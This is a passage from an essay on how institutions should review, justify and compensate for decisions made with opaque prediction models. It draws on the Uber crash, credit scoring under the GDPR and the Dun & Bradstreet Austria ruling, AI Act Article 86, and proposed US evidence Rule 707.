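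In one of her cases, the meltdown at Three Mile Island, the operators shut off emergency pumps because their instruments suggested there was too much water. Newspapers blamed human error, even though the operators had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Another example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while that software was in control. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

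The driver bears some blame, since she may have been watching a television programme on her phone. But people are bad at monitoring a machine for hours when it rarely needs them, and that was the job Uber had designed. Elish argues that the driver and the company should each be blamed in proportion to the control they had.

By this standard, the New York lawyer was not a moral crumple zone, because he could have looked up every case. A dermatologist would be one if her clinic gave her 30 seconds to confirm each of the network's scores and then blamed her for a missed melanoma. Adding a reviewer may make such a system look safer and protect its owner from blame, even if the reviewer catches no more errors.

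### When review does help

Review works best when the reviewer can compare the output with something the model did not produce or select, such as a biopsy, a law report or an alibi. A second pass by a chatbot or a line-up built around the software's suggestion doesn't provide such a comparison. A clinic can also have the dermatologist write down her judgement before she sees the model's score. This takes longer, but each disagreement then identifies a case where she or the model has made a mistake.

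The comparison has to be easy enough for people to make. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, and trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. An institution that assigns review to its most junior staff to save money is relying on the people least likely to catch a mistake.

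A reviewer also needs time and the authority to overrule the model. A caseworker who has to justify in writing only her disagreements with the software will learn to agree with it. Reviewers should also know what kinds of error to expect. For example, a radiologist who has seen a network miss small liver lesions can look for them.

Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't find the ones the model missed. A clinic can have a dermatologist examine a random sample of the moles that the network has cleared, as the historian did with her letters. This will catch only a few of the missed melanomas, but it lets the clinic estimate how common they are.

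An institution can measure whether its reviewers catch errors by mixing deliberately wrong outputs into a test, as Jabbour and her colleagues did. If a clinic's dermatologists accept most of the wrong outputs, the clinic should not count their review as a safeguard, even if they give good explanations for agreeing.

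## What standards should a decision made with an opaque model meet?

A clinic that has measured how many errors its reviewers miss still has to decide whether that number is acceptable and whether to use the network at all. The 2023 work programme approaches such decisions by contrasting predictions in biology with predictions about people. Researchers can try out a network's prediction in biology and see whether it works. Trying out a prediction about a person can have much more serious consequences, because that person's freedom may depend on it.

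Suppose a judge keeps a defendant in custody because a network rates him as likely to commit another crime. Nobody can then learn whether the network was right, because he has no chance to commit the crime. To measure how often such ratings are wrong, the court would have to release some defendants with high ratings and accept the risk of new victims. If it detains them all, the harmless ones lose months of their lives. By contrast, a chemist who makes a molecule that a network recommended loses only time and materials if it does nothing.

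Segessenmann and colleagues leave several questions open. They ask where society should use systems whose results nobody can reconstruct, and where it should not. They also ask what part causal explanations should play in judging and predicting human behaviour, who decides which values a system serves, and who gains power over whom.

Some social predictions can be tested too, however. A phone company that refuses customers because of their credit scores also never sees whether they would have paid, but it can find out cheaply. It could give a two-year contract at 10 euros a month to 200 people picked at random from those it would normally refuse. If none of them paid, it would lose 48,000 euros in fees. If 60 per cent paid, it would know that it wrongly turns away between 53 and 67 per cent of the people it refuses. The company would bear the losses from this test itself, whereas a court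 that ran a similar test could not.

The chemist learns from her experiment what a prediction is worth. If it was wrong, the loss is hers and she can discard the result. Someone who acts on an output about another person can't take any of this for granted, and has to answer four questions:

- What is the output evidence of? A credit score calculated from age and address is evidence of how people of that age in that area have paid, and only indirectly of how this applicant will pay.
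- How often is it wrong on cases like this one? An overall error rate is a poor answer if few of the tested cases resemble hers.
- Who bears the mistake? The company loses money on a customer who doesn't pay, but the applicant bears most of the cost of a wrong refusal, so the company has less reason to look for wrong refusals.
- Can anyone reverse it? The company can offer a contract a week later, but nobody can give back a month in custody.

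### Reasons that a person can contest

One proposed standard is that the person affected must get reasons she can dispute. The best argument for it is that she often knows something nobody else does. If a company says it turned her down because of three unpaid bills at her address, she can reply that she moved in last month and the bills belong to the previous tenant. Even a statistician who understood the model perfectly would not have found this mistake.

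The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas show the limits of such reasons in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguish a rule that people cannot understand from one they understand but cannot see the reason for. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she often lets her phone battery run down. The explanation may be clear, complete and true, but she still can't tell whether this is a good reason to refuse a loan.

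Explaining a model's rules does not justify them, though we rarely notice the difference when rules are familiar. If a bank refuses a loan because the repayments would exceed the applicant's income, everyone can supply the justification. Selbst and Barocas argue that we usually rely on intuition to get from describing a rule to judging it. But companies value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition does not help us judge those patterns.

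Selbst and Barocas want developers to document why a model's rules are what they are. The lender would record why it chose to predict missed payments in the first three months instead of losses over the whole loan, where the training data came from, and which alternatives it rejected. A regulator could learn from this record that nobody had asked whether battery charge was a stand-in for poverty. The record would be less useful to the applicant, who may lack the time or training to study it, and the company whose choices are in dispute would write it.

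Even good reasons don't help some people who are wrongly refused. An applicant who would have paid may be refused because most people like her don't pay, and if all the data about her are accurate, she has nothing to correct. Reasons that the company obtained with a post-hoc method may also differ from those that led to the output.

### Reliability, simple models and published errors

A standard of measured reliability does more for people with nothing to dispute. Before using a model, an institution would have to show how often it is right for the population concerned. The main advantage of this standard is that it limits how many people the institution will wrong. An outside tester can also check the model's reliability without understanding its weights. But an individual cannot defend herself with an error rate. A defendant who learns that such scores are right for 80 per cent of people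 like him cannot use that figure to show that he is among the other 20 per cent. He may also dispute who counts as "like him", since he belongs to many groups.

Rudin's proposal to prefer interpretable models has a different advantage, which is that an applicant can repeat the calculation herself. But requiring interpretable models everywhere could lead to deaths where a network finds more tumours than any simple model. The standard is also incomplete, because a simple formula is as opaque to an applicant as a network if the company keeps it secret.

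García-Martín and Lavesson (2017), in *Is it ethical to avoid error analysis?*, put the duty on researchers and developers. Error analysis means finding out under what conditions a model fails, and whether its errors are ordinary noise or follow a discriminatory pattern. In their example, which they take from Hanna Wallach and Moritz Hardt, a model that sorts user names into real and fake ones is 95 per cent accurate overall but only 50 per cent accurate for names from outside American culture. Guessing would do as well on those names. The two figures fit together if, for instance, one name in sixteen is of this kind and the model is right about 98 per cent of the others:

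15/16 × 98% + 1/16 × 50% = 95%

Publishing only the 95 per cent hides the most important fact about the model. When researchers deliberately omit such results, García-Martín and Lavesson call it falsification, a form of research fraud. They also consider it unethical to skip the analysis without any intent to deceive. For deep networks, they recommend feeding in selected inputs and studying the outputs.

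An error analysis covers only the groups and conditions that somebody thought to check. The developers of the name classifier would have found nothing if they had compared men with women. Strange errors, triggered by something people consider irrelevant, are the least likely to appear in the report. Publication helps because outsiders can look for groups that the developers overlooked, but a company checking its own product may prefer not to search thoroughly.

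### Fields in which nobody should use a model

Some critics want to keep statistical prediction out of certain decisions. Segessenmann and colleagues write that profiles and predictions can never do justice to people's dignity and freedom. A person can change her mind, and a system that treats her as the sum of her data does not allow for that. On this view, even a correct prediction can wrong someone, so lowering the error rate would not resolve the objection.

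This argument is too broad, because it would also rule out car insurance premiums that depend on the driver's age and a judge's prediction from experience that a defendant will flee. If a court bans the network, somebody still has to decide about custody. That person may make more mistakes, and the reasons for the decision may be better hidden. Anyone who proposes a ban therefore has to compare the model with whatever would replace it.

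The four questions support a narrower ban, and the case for it is strongest where the output is only evidence about a group, nobody can measure how often it is wrong, and the affected person bears the consequences of a mistake that no one can undo. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a ban of roughly this kind. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use only a profile or a personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It still allows systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

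### A phone contract for ten euros a month

For most other decisions, European law relies on giving people information and the right to object. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

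Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman (CK in the judgment) a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

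CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found the agency's explanation insufficient. The agency told CK nothing new, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act. CK then sued. The court hearing her case found that the information she had received indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal, and asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

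Calculating the score could count as an automated decision by the agency even if the phone operator made the final decision. The Court of Justice had already established this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, calculating a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

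In February 2025 the judges ruled that CK has a genuine right to an explanation. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and contest the result. A complex formula or a list of every computing step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency must give an explanation even if the calculation is complex. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different personal data would have changed the result, could be enough. The agency must also explain why its assessment differed from the favourable information it had given her.

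The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that a company invoking a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria's law is incompatible with the GDPR because, as a rule, it denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

The ruling does more to give CK reasons than to help her find out whether they are true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to each item of her data, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check for consistency. Under the ruling, an authority or court may examine such data for her, but she has no automatic right to see them. A right to an explanation also does not include a right to an accurate score, so a company can clearly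 explain how it produces scores that are wrong half the time. The ruling came more than five years after the first Austrian court found in her favour, so even a mistake about a phone contract can be hard to reverse in practice.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing. A company that has an employee seriously review each score may fall outside them, even if the review catches few errors. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person is involved.

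The right covers the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, public benefits, credit scoring and policing, but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider these harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide this explanation, even if another firm built it. In CK's case, that organisation would be the phone operator. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

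Article 86 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the fields in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its own date may not have moved. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed chapter. People will therefore probably be unable to use the right before December 2027, although a court could read the dates differently.

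One of the postponed duties concerns accuracy, which explanations do not cover. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and their makers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. This is a step towards a standard of measured reliability, though the Act sets no minimum level.

### Machine evidence in American courts

US law has long required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, but the recent dispute in the US is about using models' output as evidence in court. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may testify in federal court only if her testimony helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. A party can try to avoid this test by presenting a model's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026),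 which drafts the evidence rules for federal courts, gives the example of face recognition evidence from a witness who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. The other side can't cross-examine the software, whose flaws may be hard to detect.

According to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party offering such an output today usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to it. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and collected comments until February 2026.

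Commenters disagreed about the rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts were already admitting such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes a comment from the American Association for Justice, which feared that the rule would cover ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others expected it to favour parties who can afford technical experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department wrote a 13-page letter against the rule, and that the law professor Andrea Roth proposed limiting it to "computer-generated conclusions".

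The worry about cost is serious, but without Rule 707 a defendant still has to pay an expert to attack a system he has never seen. The rule would put the burden on the party that wants to use the output.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and revised it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" rather than everything "machine-generated", and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commentators had argued that unbiased validation tests can show reliability without an expert, so a court might admit the output of a network that nobody fully understands if it tested well enough.

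The rule is not in force and may never be. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reports that the committee first wants to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and hold a symposium. In June its parent body also took no action. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. By autumn 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

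European and American lawmakers have thus focused on different standards. The GDPR entitles CK to intelligible reasons but not to proof that her score is reliable. Rule 707 would require proof of reliability, but only when somebody offers the output at a trial, and a customer whom a company turns away never gets to trial. The rule would not have protected Robert Williams in Detroit either, because the Federal Rules of Evidence govern federal trials and don't apply to a magistrate's decision to issue an arrest warrant.

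### Compensation without blame

However strict the standards are, some people will suffer from errors that no one predicted. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the usual way of assigning blame does not work for these errors. To be culpable, a person must have known that her action was likely to cause harm, or have neglected to find out. For a strange error, the engineers meet neither condition, because they had no way yet to find out what the error would be.

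Many groups also contribute to a medical network. One company trains a general model, another adapts it to scans, and a hospital decides how to use it, so a patient may be unable to show whose decision harmed her. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore propose adding compensation that doesn't depend on finding a culprit, while continuing to look for one. Engineers who skip the error analysis remain to blame for the ordinary errors it would have revealed, and anyone who hides from patients that strange errors occur is to blame when such an error harms them.

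Critics can object that a hospital has less reason to prevent errors if it can't be at fault for them. Whether this is true depends on who pays. Suppose a hospital's network makes ten unforeseeable errors a year, each causing 50,000 euros of harm. For 100,000 euros a year, the hospital could compare every output with a second method and prevent four of them, without knowing in advance which four. The table shows what the hospital would gain from these comparisons under three arrangements.

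| Who pays for the harm | Saved by the extra checks | Does it pay the hospital to make them? |
|---|---|---|
| The patients, because nobody is at fault | Nothing | No |
| The hospital, regardless of fault | 200,000 euros | Yes |
| A fund to which 100 hospitals contribute equally | 2,000 euros | No |

The objection therefore holds for a shared fund with equal contributions. A hospital that has to pay for its own network's errors has more reason to prevent them than under a rule that requires fault. A fund could restore part of this incentive by charging more to hospitals with more errors.

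Making the hospital pay also has a drawback. If it must pay for every harmful error by the network, but for a doctor's error only when she was careless, it may keep relying on the doctor even where the network would harm fewer patients. Applying the same rule to both would avoid this, but the total cost would be higher.

A 2024 EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. But the injured person generally has to prove a defect, and the manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A manufacturer could try to use this defence for a strange error, but a court might answer that researchers have known for years that such errors occur, even if nobody could have described this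 one.

Compensation also requires someone to establish that an error happened. A patient will probably find out if a network labelled her tumour as meningitis, but an applicant whom a company wrongly refused may never be able to prove that she would have paid.

### The refusal under each standard

The judgment doesn't describe Dun & Bradstreet's method in full. The expert asked for the value given to each item of CK's data and the ranges within which that value stays the same, which suggests the method was something like a table of points. The comparison below assumes such a table, then replaces it with a deep network.

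| Standard | With a table of points | With a deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons she can contest | The agency shows her the data and the points for each item, and she can check the sum | The agency can show her the data and which changes would have reversed the result, but perhaps not the principles behind it |
| Measured reliability | The phone operator accepts a random sample of people with low scores and records who pays | The same test works, but the operator has to repeat it whenever the agency retrains the network |
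| Interpretable models only | The table qualifies, but helps her only if she can see it | The network fails, unless the agency shows that no simple model is about as accurate |
| Published error analysis | The agency reports error rates by age, sex and district | It also has to look at combinations, since the effect of an address may depend on age |
| No use in this field | A ban is hard to justify, because the contract is cheap and the operator can reverse its decision | The same holds, but the case for a ban grows if landlords or employers use the score |
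| Compensation without blame | The loss is small, and she would have to show that she would have paid | The same holds, but it would also cover a refusal caused by, say, an unusual character in her street name |

The number of inputs matters as much as the kind of model. Suppose the score depends on five facts about a person, each with four possible values. There are then only 4^5, or 1,024, possible combinations, and the agency could run a network on all of them and print the results. There are 15 ways to change a single fact about CK, and one page could show her which of them would have got her the contract. She would have a complete account of what would have made a difference, even though nobody would understand the network any better. With a hundred inputs, the agency could not run every combination and would have to choose which changes to mention.

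She still could not tell from such a page whether the reasons were good. The expert's examples of the data were date of birth, address and sex. If the page showed that she would have got the contract at a different address, she could fairly ask what her address has to do with her willingness to pay 10 euros a month. If the agency had used a table of points, it could at least name the person who assigned them and produce the payment records behind them, but with a network it could only say that the pattern had improved predictions in its data. Selbst and Barocas would then ask why the agency had let the network use addresses, a decision that people made and can explain.

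CK is entitled to the principles "actually applied". The judges did not have to decide what this would require if the agency used a network whose principles nobody can state. A strict court could hold that a company may not use such a network for these decisions, and the right to an explanation would then work much like a rule allowing only interpretable models. A more lenient court could accept counterfactuals, as the judges suggested for CK's case. Either way, the agency would have to keep the version of the network that scored her. Without it, the agency could no longer find out why its favourable account of her credit differed from the assessment that led to the refusal.
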